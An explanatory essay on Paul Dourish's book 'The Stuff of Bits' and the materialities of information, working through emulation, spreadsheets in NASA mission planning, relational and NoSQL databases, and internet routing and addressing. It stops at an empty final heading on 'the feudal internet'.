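# Paul Dourish's "The Stuff of Bits" and the materialities of information

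## What does Dourish mean by the materiality of information?

*The Stuff of Bits: An Essay on the Materialities of Information* (2017) is a book by Paul Dourish, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, who also works in the social study of technology. It is about representations, the forms in which computers hold and send information, such as a grid of cells, a table of records or a packet with an address. The materiality of a representation consists of the properties that make some uses of it easy and others hard, such as its size, how long it lasts, how finely it divides things up and how easily someone can change it. Dourish argues that these properties affect what people and institutions can do, including many who had no part in choosing the form. According to a summary of the book on the Social Science Research Council's website, representations are a material constraint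 on digital life, as are server farms, cables and power plants. The book's four cases are emulation (software that imitates a machine), spreadsheets, databases and internet protocols. Dourish uses the plural "materialities" because different representations have different properties, so a finding about spreadsheets may not hold for databases.

Dourish opposes the view that information stays the same whatever carries it. That view has a respectable origin in Claude Shannon's 1948 mathematical theory of communication. Shannon measured the information in a source by the probabilities of the messages it might send. If message i has probability pᵢ, the average information per message, in bits, is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. A fair coin toss yields one bit and a roll of a fair eight-sided die yields three. The formula has no term for the medium, whether copper, paper or light. Krippendorff (2018), in *Information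 and Cyberspace*, calls the definition mathematically abstract and tries to put it back into human terms. The abstraction also makes the theory useful, because it lets an engineer compare a telegraph with a telephone on one scale. Shannon, who worked on noisy telephone lines, still knew that noise limits how fast a channel can carry bits.

Later writers went further than Shannon. Jean-François Blanchette's *A Material History of Bits* (2011) collects examples: John Perry Barlow's 1996 declaration that in cyberspace "there is no matter here", Nicholas Negroponte's slogan about the move from atoms to bits, and the more sober textbook *Blown to Bits* (2008), which held that bits are bits on any medium and expressed the hope that lawmakers could therefore regulate information from first principles. One technical reason the idea is so easy to believe is that computers continually detect and correct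 the errors their circuits make. Casemajor's *Digital Materialisms* (2015) points out that this removes the defects by which people usually notice a medium.

Dourish had worked out much of his answer by 2011, in the working paper *Media as Material*, written with Melissa Mazmanian, a colleague at Irvine (Dourish and Mazmanian, 2011). The paper opens with a story from when Dourish managed the computers of a university research centre. A magnetic tape of eagerly awaited data arrived from the United States, but the drive on the centre's VAX minicomputer could not detect any data on it. Neither could a second VAX in the same room, nor two machines from other manufacturers elsewhere in the building. The local computing centre had no success either, until someone there sent Dourish to a long-serving employee called Harry. Harry unspooled a few feet of tape and slid over it a ring about four centimetres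 wide, in which iron filings floated in liquid between two sheets of glass. The filings lined up with the data. Harry marked two of the gaps between records, measured the distance with a ruler and calculated, correctly, that the tape held 400 bits per inch, which only the ICL mainframe could read. Every bit had been on the tape from the start, but for practical purposes the information had not arrived, because none of the machines they had tried could read it.

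Their other early example is the US National Weather Records Center. According to the historian Paul Edwards, the center worried in the early 1960s that its punched cards might weigh more than its building could support. A standard card held 80 characters, so a gigabyte takes some 13 million cards, which weigh over 35 tons. Dourish and Mazmanian are interested in how this weight affects which institutions can afford to house the data, how quickly anyone can move it or find one item in it, and eventually which observations seem worth collecting.

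Both stories are about the carrier. Someone who thinks that information is independent of its carrier could accept them without changing their mind, since they show only that carriers cost money and sometimes need a matching drive. The book's thesis is more ambitious because it concerns representations such as grids and tables, which can be stored on tape, disk or cards.

### Five senses of "material"

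The word "materiality" is part of the difficulty. Sterne counts dozens of calls for attention to materiality in the humanities and social sciences and finds little agreement on what it is. Dourish and Mazmanian distinguish five meanings relevant to digital technology.

Digital goods are possessions, and an iPhone or a Linux installation can confer status or mark someone as a member of a group, much as a car can. Networks change the spaces people live in; people may have to find the corner of a house where the phone gets a signal, for example. Producing digital technology takes land, electricity, labour, capital and a body of law, and leaves toxic waste. Information is also a metaphor that affects research. When biologists treat living things as information, research funding shifts, and whatever fits the metaphor badly, such as emotion, gets overlooked. The remaining meaning is representation.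 People encounter information in forms such as columns of numbers or database records, which make some questions about it easy to ask and others awkward.

They concede that the five are hard to separate in practice, but they focus on representation, and the rest of the paper suggests why. Scholars had already argued that the forms writing takes shape how people know things. Jack Goody, an anthropologist, linked lists to classification and ordering, hierarchies to generalization and grouping, and tables to comparison. Walter Ong argued that the idea of reciting a poem word for word makes sense only where there is a written text to check the recital against. Thomas Green and Marian Petre brought a similar approach to computing, with a vocabulary for programming notations that includes "viscosity", meaning how hard it is to make a change. But they studied what a programmer sees on the screen,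 which left the forms inside the machine unexamined.

Dourish and Mazmanian also challenge "computational thinking", which the computer scientist Jeannette Wing had promoted in 2006 as a basic skill alongside mathematics and logic. They argue that if data structures have histories and particular properties, then the computational thinking that schools teach is one version among several possible ones.

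Their evidence that such things matter to institutions comes partly from Rebecca Grinter's 2005 study of amateur camera clubs. The clubs ran competitions with a category for prints that the photographers had made themselves. This rule was clear enough when members used darkrooms, but digital cameras raised the questions of whether members had to own the printer and whether using a machine in a shop counted. Another category, for nature photographs, excluded any sign of human activity, even fence posts and mown lawns, which Photoshop can remove. The clubs could hardly ban alteration, because altering the image in the darkroom was the craft they most admired. A digital print may therefore look almost the same as a film print and still disrupt the rules of the competition. However, chemistry, software, price and speed all changed together, so we can't tell from Grinter's clubs how much of the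 upset came from the form of the image file. This weakens the case as evidence for the importance of representation.

The literary scholar Matthew Kirschenbaum had studied a subject close to Dourish's in his 2008 work on the hard drive, which Blanchette explains. Kirschenbaum distinguished two kinds of digital materiality. Forensic materiality rests on the principle that no two physical things are exactly alike. For example, the head of a disk drive never returns to quite the same position, so a strip of old data can survive along the edge of an overwritten track. Formal materiality includes the constraints that file formats put on data. JPEG compression permanently discards detail, and a reader can't search for a word in a page saved as a TIFF image. Dourish's grids and tables are mostly examples of formal materiality.

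Blanchette studies the layers of software that hide the hardware. An operating system frees a programmer from having to know which processor or disk is underneath, but it sacrifices some efficiency, and engineers have to reconsider that trade-off with each new generation of hardware. Blanchette is interested in how they ration processing power, storage and connections. Dourish instead starts with the form of information and looks outward to the people who have to work with it.

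### Emulation as a test

The book's third chapter is about emulation, in which a program makes one computer behave like another so that it can run the other's software. Emulation seems hard to describe as material, because software has replaced the old machine, and if anything digital is immaterial, this should be.

Furste (2025), in *Stuff You Can Click*, describes emulation as a present-day "host" running an old "guest". Each family of processors has its own instruction set, a list of numbers that make the hardware add, store, jump and so on. A program on an old floppy disk is a string of these numbers for one family. The emulator sets aside some of the host's memory to represent the guest's memory, and a few variables to represent its registers, the small stores inside the processor. It then repeatedly fetches the number at the current address, looks up what the guest's processor would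 have done with it, does the same thing using the host's instructions, and moves on. On the 6502, a processor in many home computers of the 1970s and 1980s, 169 followed by 5 means "put 5 in the accumulator". The emulator writes 5 into the variable for the accumulator, records that the result is neither zero nor negative, and moves forward two places.

Old games often need more than this, because their programmers relied on how long operations took. The Atari 2600, a 1977 console with a cheaper version of the 6502, illustrates the precision involved, though the example is not Dourish's. The console didn't have enough memory for a whole picture, so the program had to feed the graphics chip line by line while the beam crossed the television screen. In the North American version, each line lasted 228 ticks of the graphics clock, 160 of which drew visible dots. The processor advanced once every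 three ticks, so the program had 228 / 3 = 76 cycles per line, and the beam moved three dots in each cycle. A typical instruction that wrote to the graphics chip took three cycles, so if the write came one instruction late, the change appeared 3 × 3 = 9 dots too far to the right.

A 3 GHz processor runs about 190,000 cycles in the time one of those lines takes. So the emulator has to count the emulated machine's cycles, work out where the beam would have been, and draw the dots accordingly, instead of running the old instructions as fast as it can.

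Other games depended on the screen's refresh rate or on disk defects, though these examples are again not Dourish's. *Space Invaders* (1978) moved one alien at each screen refresh, so the game got harder as the player shot aliens, because each remaining alien moved more often. Some publishers deliberately put unstable spots on their games' floppy disks to prevent copying. The game read the same spot twice and would start only if the two readings differed. A copy without the defect gives the same reading both times, so the game doesn't start. An emulator therefore has to imitate the defect to run these games.

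Even a faithful emulator is affected by the devices it runs on and the habits of its users. Furste describes Infinite Mac, a hobbyist site by Mihai Parparita that runs old Macintosh systems in a web browser. In System 7.1, a menu closes unless the user holds down the mouse button. Visitors today take this for a bug in the website, though it accurately copies the original. The emulated Macs often run several times faster than the originals did. Phones have no mouse, so Parparita had to convert touches into input the old system accepts.

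Dourish calls this rematerialization. The word appears in the title of a chapter on emulation that he wrote for *Digital Materialities*, a collection by Pink, Ardévol and Lanzeni, before his own book came out. It means that the imitation gains a new material basis rather than doing without one. The game no longer runs on its original chips with a picture tube and a joystick, but on another processor with a flat screen and a keyboard, which have their own limits. Rosenthal (2015), in a report on emulation as a way to preserve old software, defines a virtual machine as a computer with no separate physical existence, which implies that it still exists physically through the machine that runs it.

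Dourish and Mazmanian's 2011 paper already describes a more serious case of the same thing, without using the name. It draws on Hugh Gusterson's studies of American nuclear weapons scientists, who had to replace test explosions with computer simulations after the test bans. The scientists now depended on supercomputers and mathematical models to learn about a warhead. Some thought it dangerous and arrogant to design weapons without explosions that could prove them wrong, while others expected the simulations to give a deeper understanding of fusion. Someone who doubts an emulated game may be able to compare it with a surviving console, but the scientists could no longer check a simulation against a test explosion, so its limits also limited what they could know.

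Still, the success of emulators is a little awkward for Dourish. Programmers got the old games to work by writing down the original machine's timing, the behavior of the display's electron beam and even the faults, and then running that description on a different machine. If a property can be written down and reproduced this way, it seems to be part of the information after all.

### Material, or only formal?

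Suppose a database table has one row for each household. Nobody can use it to find out about a single person, whether it is stored on punched cards, a magnetic disk or flash memory. The limit comes from the table's structure, and structure was supposed to survive a change of medium, so why call it material?

The theory of computation makes this worse. Alan Turing's work of the 1930s implies that any general-purpose computer can carry out whatever computation another can, given enough time and memory. Furste notes that emulation depends on this. If any machine can imitate any other, and a programmer can turn a table into a list and back without losing anything, then no representation seems to rule anything out. Looking for something material at a lower level doesn't obviously help either. *A Matter of Digital Materiality* describes a digital system as a series of abstractions from the screen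 down to the voltages.

We can piece together a reply from Dourish's writing. The 2011 paper is about the questions people can *easily* ask, and Turing equivalence doesn't guarantee ease. Suppose a list holds a billion names. If the list is unordered, finding a name means looking at half a billion entries on average. If it is alphabetical, a search that halves the range at each step needs about 30 looks. At a millionth of a second per look, the first search takes over eight minutes and the second takes 30 millionths of a second. Any computer can turn the first list into the second, but a clerk with a customer on the phone still can't use the first one. In *Algorithms and their others* (2016), Dourish starts from the computer scientist Niklaus Wirth's formula that algorithms plus data structures make programs. He asks what people lose sight of when they look only at the algorithm, and the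 data structure is an obvious candidate.

This seems to me a sufficient answer to the argument from universal simulation, but a much weaker justification for the word "material". Alphabetical order saves the same number of steps in a computer as in a card index. A critic could accept every consequence Dourish describes and still say that the book is about the consequences of form.

Dourish's argument is stronger when the form stays fixed and the hardware changes. If the alphabetical list is stored on magnetic tape, the drive has to wind the tape to reach each entry. A halving search, which jumps back and forth, then spends most of its time winding, and it may be quicker to read straight through. On a disk, the jumps are quick and the halving search makes sense again. The names, their order and the mathematics are the same in both cases. What a person can practically do with the list can fairly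 be called "material", because it depends on the form and the machine together and can't be predicted from Shannon's measure or Turing's result. Blanchette finds something close to this in the history of operating systems.

"Materiality" describes the household table less well. Somebody decided that each row should stand for a household, so a new drive cannot recover data about the individual people. Reversing that decision may become very expensive once there are millions of rows and a staff trained to fill them in. That expense is material, but the original limit was a choice about what to record. Dourish and Mazmanian's list of material properties, which includes size, durability, flexibility and mutability, does not separate limits that better hardware would relax from those it would not. It is therefore worth asking which kind of limit applies in each case, whether for spreadsheets,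 databases or network protocols.

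## How do spreadsheets and databases shape what organisations can record and ask?

The book's chapter on spreadsheets draws on ethnographic work that Dourish and several colleagues did on large-scale science. *Dynamic Reconfiguration in Planetary Exploration*, by Mazmanian, Cohn and Dourish, describes what was probably the setting, a NASA mission to the outer solar system. The paper is based on nine months of fieldwork between 2009 and 2011. The mission had just over 200 staff and a spacecraft that had orbited its planet since 2004. Radio signals took about 90 minutes each way, so the staff couldn't steer the craft in real time and had to turn every observation into commands well in advance. The craft also had to rotate to point an instrument at a target, so scientists across the United States and Europe had to negotiate over who would observe what and when. Marisa Cohn sat in on about two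 hundred of the meetings this work required.

In the abstract for *How Spreadsheets Shape Organizational Life* (Microsoft Research, 2016), a talk given while the book was in progress, Dourish recalls being struck that people used spreadsheets as part of meetings as well as for keeping documents. In the book, he calls a meeting that people organise around a shared spreadsheet a "spreadsheet event". Nardi and Miller (1990), in *An ethnographic study of distributed problem solving in spreadsheet development*, had already found that people with different levels of programming skill and subject knowledge worked together on nearly all the spreadsheets in the workplaces they studied. Dourish adds the question of how the spreadsheet's grid affects the conversation in a meeting.

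In an invented but plausible example, a planning spreadsheet has a row for each period of an orbit and a column for each instrument. Before anyone has typed a value, the people in the room can see which decisions they have to make and roughly how many. The chair can work down the rows, and a blank in the camera's column means that the camera team has yet to answer. The empty grid serves as an agenda as well as a structure for the data. It also makes some contributions hard to record. A scientist may want to say that two observations are worth making only if both go ahead, but the grid has no cell for a fact about a pair of cells, so it ends up in a comment or in somebody's memory. As Dourish points out, there is no inherent reason for data to sit on a grid.

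Dourish also discusses the granularity of spreadsheets and how easily people can move them around. The cell is the smallest unit that people can conveniently point to, colour in or change, so a group tends to argue about one cell at a time. Because the file holds the numbers, formulas and layout together, a colleague in Europe can open the whole plan before a teleconference. But that colleague can also change a private copy, and then somebody has to work out which version the group should use. A faster computer would not help much, because these limits come from the form of the spreadsheet.

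### Does the spreadsheet shape the team?

The sociologist Janet Vertesi studied two NASA missions that planned their work with different software. In an interview with the American Institute of Physics, she describes planners on a Saturn mission colouring spreadsheet cells green, yellow, orange and pink, while a Mars rover team used PowerPoint to draw arrows and boxes on large images taken from the rovers' point of view. Digitopoly's *The Organisational Choice of PowerPoint versus Excel* (2015) reports the same comparison with the missions disguised. Separate groups on "Team Excel" controlled separate instruments within a hierarchy, while no group on "Team PowerPoint" owned an instrument and everybody decided together where to send the robot.

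The match between tool and team doesn't show which came first. Divided ownership of instruments would make a grid attractive even to people who had never seen one. Vertesi writes that the tools "reproduced" each team's social order, which allows for influence in both directions. The Mars team's work also counts against the idea that software dictates its use. The team used PowerPoint, which critics such as Edward Tufte had blamed for dumbing down communication, as a drawing board, and used none of the ready-made templates with titles and bullet points.

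A better test would keep the team and change the software, which is roughly what happened on the mission that Mazmanian and colleagues describe. The laboratory asked its navigators to replace their old software, parts of which dated from the 1960s, with a new package, MONTE. The old code contained constants that navigators had adjusted over the years as they learned about the spacecraft. They tried to transfer these constants to MONTE but gave up, partly because the two programming languages stored and computed numbers differently. The two systems then calculated different paths for the spacecraft. The team planned to run both for several months and was still doing so years later. Other teams were used to making decisions with the old charts, and one navigator explained that when colleagues called the new software broken, they meant it did not work *like* the old software.

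This is stronger evidence than the comparison of the two missions, because the craft and the organisation stayed roughly the same. But the algorithms changed too, so it doesn't isolate the effect of representation.

### Tables and documents

A database is an organised collection of data together with software for adding to it, changing it and searching it. Margo Seltzer explains in *Beyond relational databases* that early application programs depended on how the data was laid out on the disk. Reorganising the disk was expensive because programmers then had to rewrite the programs. In 1970 Edgar Codd, a researcher at IBM, proposed that people should see only tables and not have to know how the machine arranges them, a principle called data independence. The user describes the result they want, usually in a language called SQL, and a part of the software called the optimizer works out how to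 find it.

Suppose Ada and Ben share a house in Leeds, and Ada also has a flat in Hull. A relational database would typically hold this in three tables.

| person_id | name |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ada |
| 2 | Ben |

| address_id | street | town |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 Mill Lane | Leeds |
| 11 | 9 Dock Street | Hull |

| person_id | address_id |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 11 |
| 2 | 10 |

The numbers in the first column of the first two tables are keys, each of which identifies one row. The third table uses those keys to link people with addresses. To find who lives with Ben, the database takes his key, 2, finds it in the third table next to address 10, finds the other row with address 10, and looks up person 1, who is Ada. Matching rows by shared values like this is called a join, and it lets the database answer a question about housemates without anyone having planned for it.

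A document database would more likely keep each person as one record with the addresses nested inside:

```
{ "name": "Ada",
  "addresses": [ { "street": "4 Mill Lane", "town": "Leeds" },
                 { "street": "9 Dock Street", "town": "Hull" } ] }

{ "name": "Ben",
  "addresses": [ { "street": "4 Mill Lane", "town": "Leeds" } ] }
```

Both versions contain the same facts, but the work involved in using them differs.

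| Task | Linked tables | Nested documents |
|---|---|---|
| Show Ada with all her addresses | Match rows across three tables | Read one document |
| Find everyone at 4 Mill Lane | Start from the address and follow the keys back | Search every person, unless someone has built an index of addresses |
| Correct a misspelt street name | Change one row | Change every document that contains it |
| Note something new about Ben alone | Add a column or another table | Add a field to Ben's document |
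| Record an empty house | Add a row to the address table | No place for it |

If 300 people live in a tower block and the owner renames it, the tables need one change and the documents need 300. If a program misses one of those documents, the database has two names for the same building. With tables, though, a website that mostly shows people their own details would constantly perform joins to support queries it rarely runs. The second row of the table is a clear example of what Dourish and Mazmanian meant by questions that a form makes easy or awkward.

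Data independence hides only how a database stores its data. Codd wanted users to be able to forget about the machine, and they largely can, which seems to challenge Dourish's argument. But someone still has to decide that people and addresses get separate tables, and everyone who uses the database afterwards works with that decision. Hiding the storage also takes effort. In *What Goes Around Comes Around... And Around*, a 2024 survey of twenty years of database history, Stonebraker and Pavlo call the optimizer the hardest part of a database system to build, even after fifty years of improvement.

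### Why companies left the relational model

In the 2000s, the inner workings of databases became hard to ignore because the largest internet companies had more data and more users than one computer could serve. Stonebraker and Pavlo, who firmly favour relational databases, accept that the relational systems then used to handle transactions did not scale well enough.

Google built MapReduce in 2003 to process its copy of the web. To count the links to each website, for example, every machine reads a share of the pages and records a pair, such as "example.com, 1", for each link it finds. The system then collects all the pairs for one site on one machine, which adds them up. Nobody has to design tables first. But MapReduce processed data in large batches, and Google wanted to update its copy of the web continuously, so it moved that job to Bigtable, another of its systems. Bigtable could hold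 petabytes of data on thousands of ordinary servers, according to Schwarz's university lecture slides, *No SQL Databases*. It found records by a single key and did not offer joins. Amazon's Dynamo, from 2007, was even simpler. It stored each value under a key and left the application to interpret the value.

These systems and their many imitators became known as NoSQL. Dourish wrote about them in a 2014 article, *NoSQL: The Shifting Materialities of Database Technology*, and later in the book's database chapter, which compares them with relational databases on four properties: granularity, associativity, multiplicity and convergence.

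Granularity is the size of the pieces that a database can handle. A relational database can change Ada's street and leave the rest of her record alone. A plain key-value store like Dynamo can only fetch or replace her whole record, because it stores the record as a string of bytes. If two programs fetch the record at the same moment, and one changes the street while the other changes the phone number, whichever saves last may wipe out the other's change.

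Associativity concerns how pieces of data are connected. Relational tables connect records through shared values when someone runs a query, and the query can go in either direction. Nesting fixes the connection in advance and in one direction, such as from a person to her addresses. To find who lives at an address, a programmer has to build an index or write the search by hand.

Multiplicity links the form of the data to the hardware that stores it. A large system spreads its data over many machines and keeps several copies in case a machine fails. Dynamo calculates a number from each key to decide which machines should hold the record. Ada's nested document is stored whole, so one machine can answer a request for it. If her name is on one machine and her addresses are on two others, the same request has to wait for messages across the network. The nested form wasted space and effort on a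 single computer, but it can be sensible when the data is spread over a thousand.

Once there are copies of the data, somebody has to decide how and when they converge, or come to agree. If Ada moves house and the change reaches one copy before another, a query in between may return her old address. Suppose a system keeps three copies, waits for two of them to confirm each change and consults two for each query. Since 2 + 2 is more than 3, at least one of the two consulted has the new address, so long as the usual machines are reachable. Waiting for only one copy is faster, but the answer may be out of date. That may be tolerable for a shopping basket. A bank, though, can't let someone withdraw the same money twice, and relational databases traditionally offered transactions, which make a group of changes succeed or fail together.

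Multiplicity and convergence depend on both the form and the machine, as with the alphabetical list on tape. Between 1990 and 2007, the relational model stayed the same but the number of machines underneath it changed, so an operation that had needed few computing resources came to need many.

### The databaseable

The empty house in the table above is a different sort of problem, because the documents include a house only as part of a person's record. A housing officer could not get a list of empty houses from them, however fast the computer. A designer could add a separate collection of houses, but only after someone noticed that the empty ones were missing. Dourish uses the term "the databaseable" for the general issue of which things people can put into a database in a form it can process, and which they have to leave out or reshape.

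Dourish also claims that a database can come to drive what an institution does as well as record it. In an invented example, a council starts a table of residents to keep track of them, and later uses it to send out voting papers and allocate school places. A family without a row gets neither, and has to get into the table before the council will treat it as living there. Staff who used to correct the table to match the town now ask the family for whatever the table requires.

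This is plausible, but the chapter is mainly about how databases work and does not trace such a change in an actual office. In her review of the book, Marlene Manoff complains more generally that Dourish says too little about social consequences. The council could still accept a letter from a landlord and add the family by hand, but the database makes the exception slower and more expensive than the rule, and with 200,000 residents that can be enough to discourage exceptions.

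### The return to SQL

NoSQL databases soon became more like relational ones. In December 2014, the year of Dourish's article, a columnist in DBTA's *Big Data Notes* asked whether adding SQL and transactions to a non-relational database simply led back to the relational database. Stonebraker and Pavlo report that almost every NoSQL system had a SQL interface by the end of the 2010s, though MongoDB, the most popular document database, added one only in 2021. MongoDB, Cassandra and Amazon's DynamoDB also added transactions. Google had replaced eventual agreement between copies with transactions in its Spanner database in 2012, and had dropped MapReduce by 2014. Stonebraker and Pavlo expect document and relational databases to become practically identical.

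Stonebraker is not neutral, since he has spent a career building relational systems and predicted in 2005 that the challengers of that period would fail too. But the additions to the products are a matter of record, and the reason given for them, that customers asked for transactions, complicates Dourish's argument. If institutions could demand their old guarantees back and get them, then they shaped the representation at least as much as it shaped them. The relational products of the 2000s could not run across many machines, but engineers later built ones that could, so the limit seems to have been in those products rather than in the relational model.

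This rules out a strong version of the argument, in which large-scale hardware pushes organisations towards looser forms of data that they then have to accept. It is a weaker objection to the version Dourish needs, in which limits depend on the form of the data and the machine together. Such limits should change when engineers improve the machine, as the phrase "shifting materialities" in his article's title suggests. Customers would probably not have pressed for transactions if having them made no difference to what they could do.

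The gap has mostly closed for two of the four properties, multiplicity and convergence, because new relational systems spread data over many machines and keep the copies in agreement. The two forms still differ in granularity and associativity, but a designer can now choose between them within the same product. The SQL standard added support for nested JSON data, the format of Ada's document above, in 2016. Ada's addresses can now go in a linked table or be nested inside her row, though the second design still leaves out the empty house. The picture of two rival kinds of software is therefore out of date, but the choice between the two forms remains.

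Organisations also live with old database choices for decades. Stonebraker and Pavlo note that many still run IMS, an IBM database from the late 1960s that arranges data in hierarchies, because moving off it is expensive and risky. No start-up would choose it today. Stonebraker and Pavlo, who have no interest in defending Dourish, attribute its survival to the "stickiness" of data, which is close to what he means by durability.

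In *Relational data paradigms* (2020), Thomer and Wickett studied four scientific databases in unconventional forms, such as spreadsheets or sets of files linked by code. They started from the fact that people who use databases often have a different idea of what a database is than textbooks do. The makers of the four databases had dropped some of the constraints of relational databases but kept some of the main relational ways of organising data. So data can keep a relational form without the software that Codd's followers built for it. Someone can copy Ada and Ben's three tables into three sheets of a spreadsheet, including the keys, and a reader will still be able to follow the links. But an ordinary spreadsheet will also accept a row that puts Ben at address 12, which doesn't exist, while a relational database can be set to refuse it.

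## Is the internet decentralised by design?

In *Not The Internet, but This Internet* (2015), Dourish questions the common belief that the internet is decentralised by design. No central office decides where messages go, so people assume that nobody can control what the internet carries. According to a well-known slogan from the early 1990s, the internet even treats censorship as damage and routes around it. Dourish asks what people are comparing the internet with. Most of them have only ever used one internet, so they can't tell which of its features come from computer networks in general and which from this particular one.

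In the 1990s Dourish worked at two companies that adopted TCP/IP, the protocols, or agreed rules and message formats, that computers on the internet use to communicate. One of the companies, Xerox, already had a worldwide network with its own protocols, which relied on a directory called the Clearinghouse. The directory listed every user, workstation, printer and mailing list, and controlled who could use what. Many servers held copies of it, but only administrators could change it, so anyone adding a workstation had to go through one. The Unix workstations that were then becoming popular used TCP/IP, and their owners could define users and addresses on the machine itself. Research groups at Xerox set up TCP/IP networks without permission and linked them over the company's leased lines. The company tolerated this and later supported it, and the groups became somewhat less dependent on corporate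 IT.

Apple's move from AppleTalk to TCP/IP, by contrast, made people rely more on network administrators. AppleTalk needed hardly any administration, because each Macintosh chose its own address and found printers without a server. With TCP/IP, somebody had to run a server to hand out addresses and another to translate names into addresses.

These are one man's recollections of two workplaces, but they show that TCP/IP doesn't always loosen control. It loosened control at Xerox because the earlier network was so tightly managed. Apple's dependence on administrators wasn't permanent, since engineers later added AppleTalk's self-configuration to TCP/IP in software such as Bonjour.

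### How a packet finds its way

A computer that sends a photograph first cuts it into packets, each labelled with the address of its destination. In version 4 of the Internet Protocol (IPv4), an address is 32 bits long, which allows about 4.3 billion different addresses. People write an address as four numbers, such as 128.195.188.233. The first part identifies a network and the rest identifies a machine on that network.

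Routers are computers that connect networks. Each one keeps a table of rules, such as "for addresses that start with 128.195, use this link". When a packet arrives, the router finds the rule that most closely matches the packet's address and sends the packet down that link. The next router does the same with its own table. While writing a chapter on routing for Parks and Starosielski's *Signal Traffic* (2015), Dourish traced the route from a Paris hotel lobby to his university's web server in California. It crossed more than twenty networks, and no single router needed to store the whole route.

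Routers get their rules from neighbouring routers. An organisation that runs its own network, such as a university or a telephone company, is called an autonomous system, and these systems exchange routes using the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). Suppose a university announces to its internet provider that it can reach the addresses starting with 128.195. The provider adds itself to the path and passes the announcement to the carriers it connects with, which do the same, until a router in Paris has a rule for those addresses. A network that receives two paths often uses the shorter one, but its owner can set a policy that prefers a cheaper partner. If a cable breaks, the networks that used it withdraw the route, and their neighbours switch to another path if they have one.

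So the popular claim that the internet is decentralised is right about routing decisions, which thousands of organisations make separately. Size starts to matter with addresses and routing tables.

### Who gets a place in the table?

Until 1993, internet addresses came in blocks of three sizes: about 16.8 million, 65,536 or 256. Xerox had one of the largest blocks, with every address that started with 13, and Dourish doubts that it used them all. For a company with 1,000 machines, a block of 256 was too small, and a block of 65,536 would have left over 98% of the addresses idle. Four blocks of 256 would have provided 1,024 addresses, but routers all over the world would then have needed four rules to reach one company.

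The scheme that replaced these classes lets the boundary between network and machine fall at any bit. With ten bits for the machine, the company gets 2¹⁰ = 1,024 addresses in a single block, which needs only one rule. Large blocks waste addresses, while small ones fill up the tables. Dourish uses this history to argue that the politics of handing out addresses and the technical difficulty of growing tables are the same problem.

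APNIC's *BGP in 2025* (2026), an annual measurement by the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, reports about 1,050,000 IPv4 routes in the global routing table in January 2026, up from 906,000 four years earlier. The routes came from 77,900 autonomous systems, of which 11,400 carried traffic for others. There is no official copy of the table because each network receives a slightly different set of routes.

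The table's size matters because a router has little time to search it. If packets average 900 bytes, one arrives every 72 nanoseconds on a link that carries 100 gigabits per second. A halving search through a million entries takes about 20 looks. If each look takes ten nanoseconds, the search takes 200. Manufacturers therefore often use a special memory that compares an address with every entry at once, which APNIC describes as one of the most expensive parts of a fast router. That memory has a fixed size. Hilliard (2025), writing on a mailing list for network operators, thought it almost certain that some equipment still in use had room for only 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries. When the table outgrows the memory, such a router may send packets the wrong way or lose them. This limit depends on the form and the machine together, as with the alphabetical list on tape.

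Every router that holds the full routing table has to store each route, whoever announced it. On 1 November 2025 the US Department of Agriculture withdrew 3,122 routes, and the next day it was announcing 23, which covered 3.1 million addresses. The withdrawal freed thousands of entries in routers all over the world, but nobody could have forced the department to do it.

To protect themselves, most network operators follow a convention of ignoring announcements for blocks of fewer than 256 addresses. A household or a small club therefore can't get its own place in the routing table. It has to use addresses that belong to its provider, and give them up if it switches. A university with its own block and its own autonomous system can connect to several carriers and drop one of them without changing any addresses. The addressing scheme gives the university a kind of independence that the household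 can't have, even though none of its rules refer to either.

In the book, Dourish calls the internet "not so much a network of networks as a network of institutions". Institutions already ran their own networks and wanted to keep control of them, and engineers wrote that arrangement into the protocols for exchanging routes. BGP's predecessor, for instance, had a rule that a gateway could advertise only the routes inside its own organisation, which gave a few official gateways authority over how outsiders reached that organisation. The chapter in Parks and Starosielski's collection describes this kind of centralisation as "a consequence of practicality" rather than of corporate subversion or state intrusion.

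### Othernets

Dourish calls networks built differently from today's internet "othernets". They supply the comparison that he thinks the usual claims lack.

Fidonet began with bulletin boards, home computers that people dialled into over the telephone to read and post messages. Tom Jennings wrote the Fido software in San Francisco in 1984, and soon updated it so that the boards could call one another and exchange messages. The network grew from about 500 nodes at the end of 1985 to almost 2,000 in 1987, 12,000 in 1991 and over 35,000 in 1995. Any node could call any other directly. But the original software allowed only 250 nodes, all on one list that Jennings maintained himself. Within a year he and others had to divide the network into regions and local nets, which spread the job of keeping the list and let nodes pool their messages for long-distance calls. The new structure was more hierarchical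 than the flat list but depended less on one person. It also reflected telephone prices, since local calls in the United States were generally free.

Usenet linked Unix computers that also called each other at intervals to copy files. It had no global system of addresses, so anyone who sent an email had to spell out the route. To reach Dourish, they might write:

`seismo!mcvax!ukc!itspna!jpd`

The sender's computer passed the message to seismo, a machine at the Center for Seismic Studies in Virginia. Seismo removed its own name and sent the message to mcvax in Amsterdam with the address `mcvax!ukc!itspna!jpd`. Mcvax passed it to ukc at the University of Kent, and ukc passed it to itspna, where "jpd" had an account. The shorter address `seismo!ukc!itspna!jpd` would have failed, because seismo didn't call ukc.

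With addresses like this, everybody who wrote to Dourish needed to know every link between their computer and his. If seismo stopped calling mcvax, every address that used that link stopped working. People coped by giving their addresses from a well-known site onwards, such as `...!seismo!mcvax!itspna!jpd`, where the dots meant "however you normally get to seismo". A handful of sites became a backbone in this way, at first through habit and later by design, although the software treated all machines alike. Addresses were probably not the only cause, because calls across the Atlantic were expensive and few sites would have made them regularly under any addressing scheme.

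An internet address identifies the destination and routers choose the route, so an address can stay valid when a link breaks. However, two machines can't use the same public address, so somebody has to coordinate who gets which. The internet avoided Usenet's dependence on well-known sites, but it needed central registries instead.

DECnet, a network that the computer manufacturer Digital sold to companies, shows that a network's basic layout is not enough to tell whether it is decentralised. Its computers communicated as peers, much as they do with TCP/IP, but Digital built in management tools and expected one organisation to plan the whole network. Its 16-bit addresses limited it to 64,449 machines, which was plenty for a company but far too few for a worldwide network.

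Delay-tolerant networks do not assume that a complete path to the destination exists when a message is sent. TCP, the part of TCP/IP that manages connections, normally has to send a request and wait for a reply before it sends any data. If a radio signal took 90 minutes to reach a spacecraft, that would mean a three-hour wait. In a delay-tolerant network, each machine stores the message until the next link becomes available, which may take days. Fidonet's nodes had already stored messages in a similar way between phone calls.

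### The feudal internet

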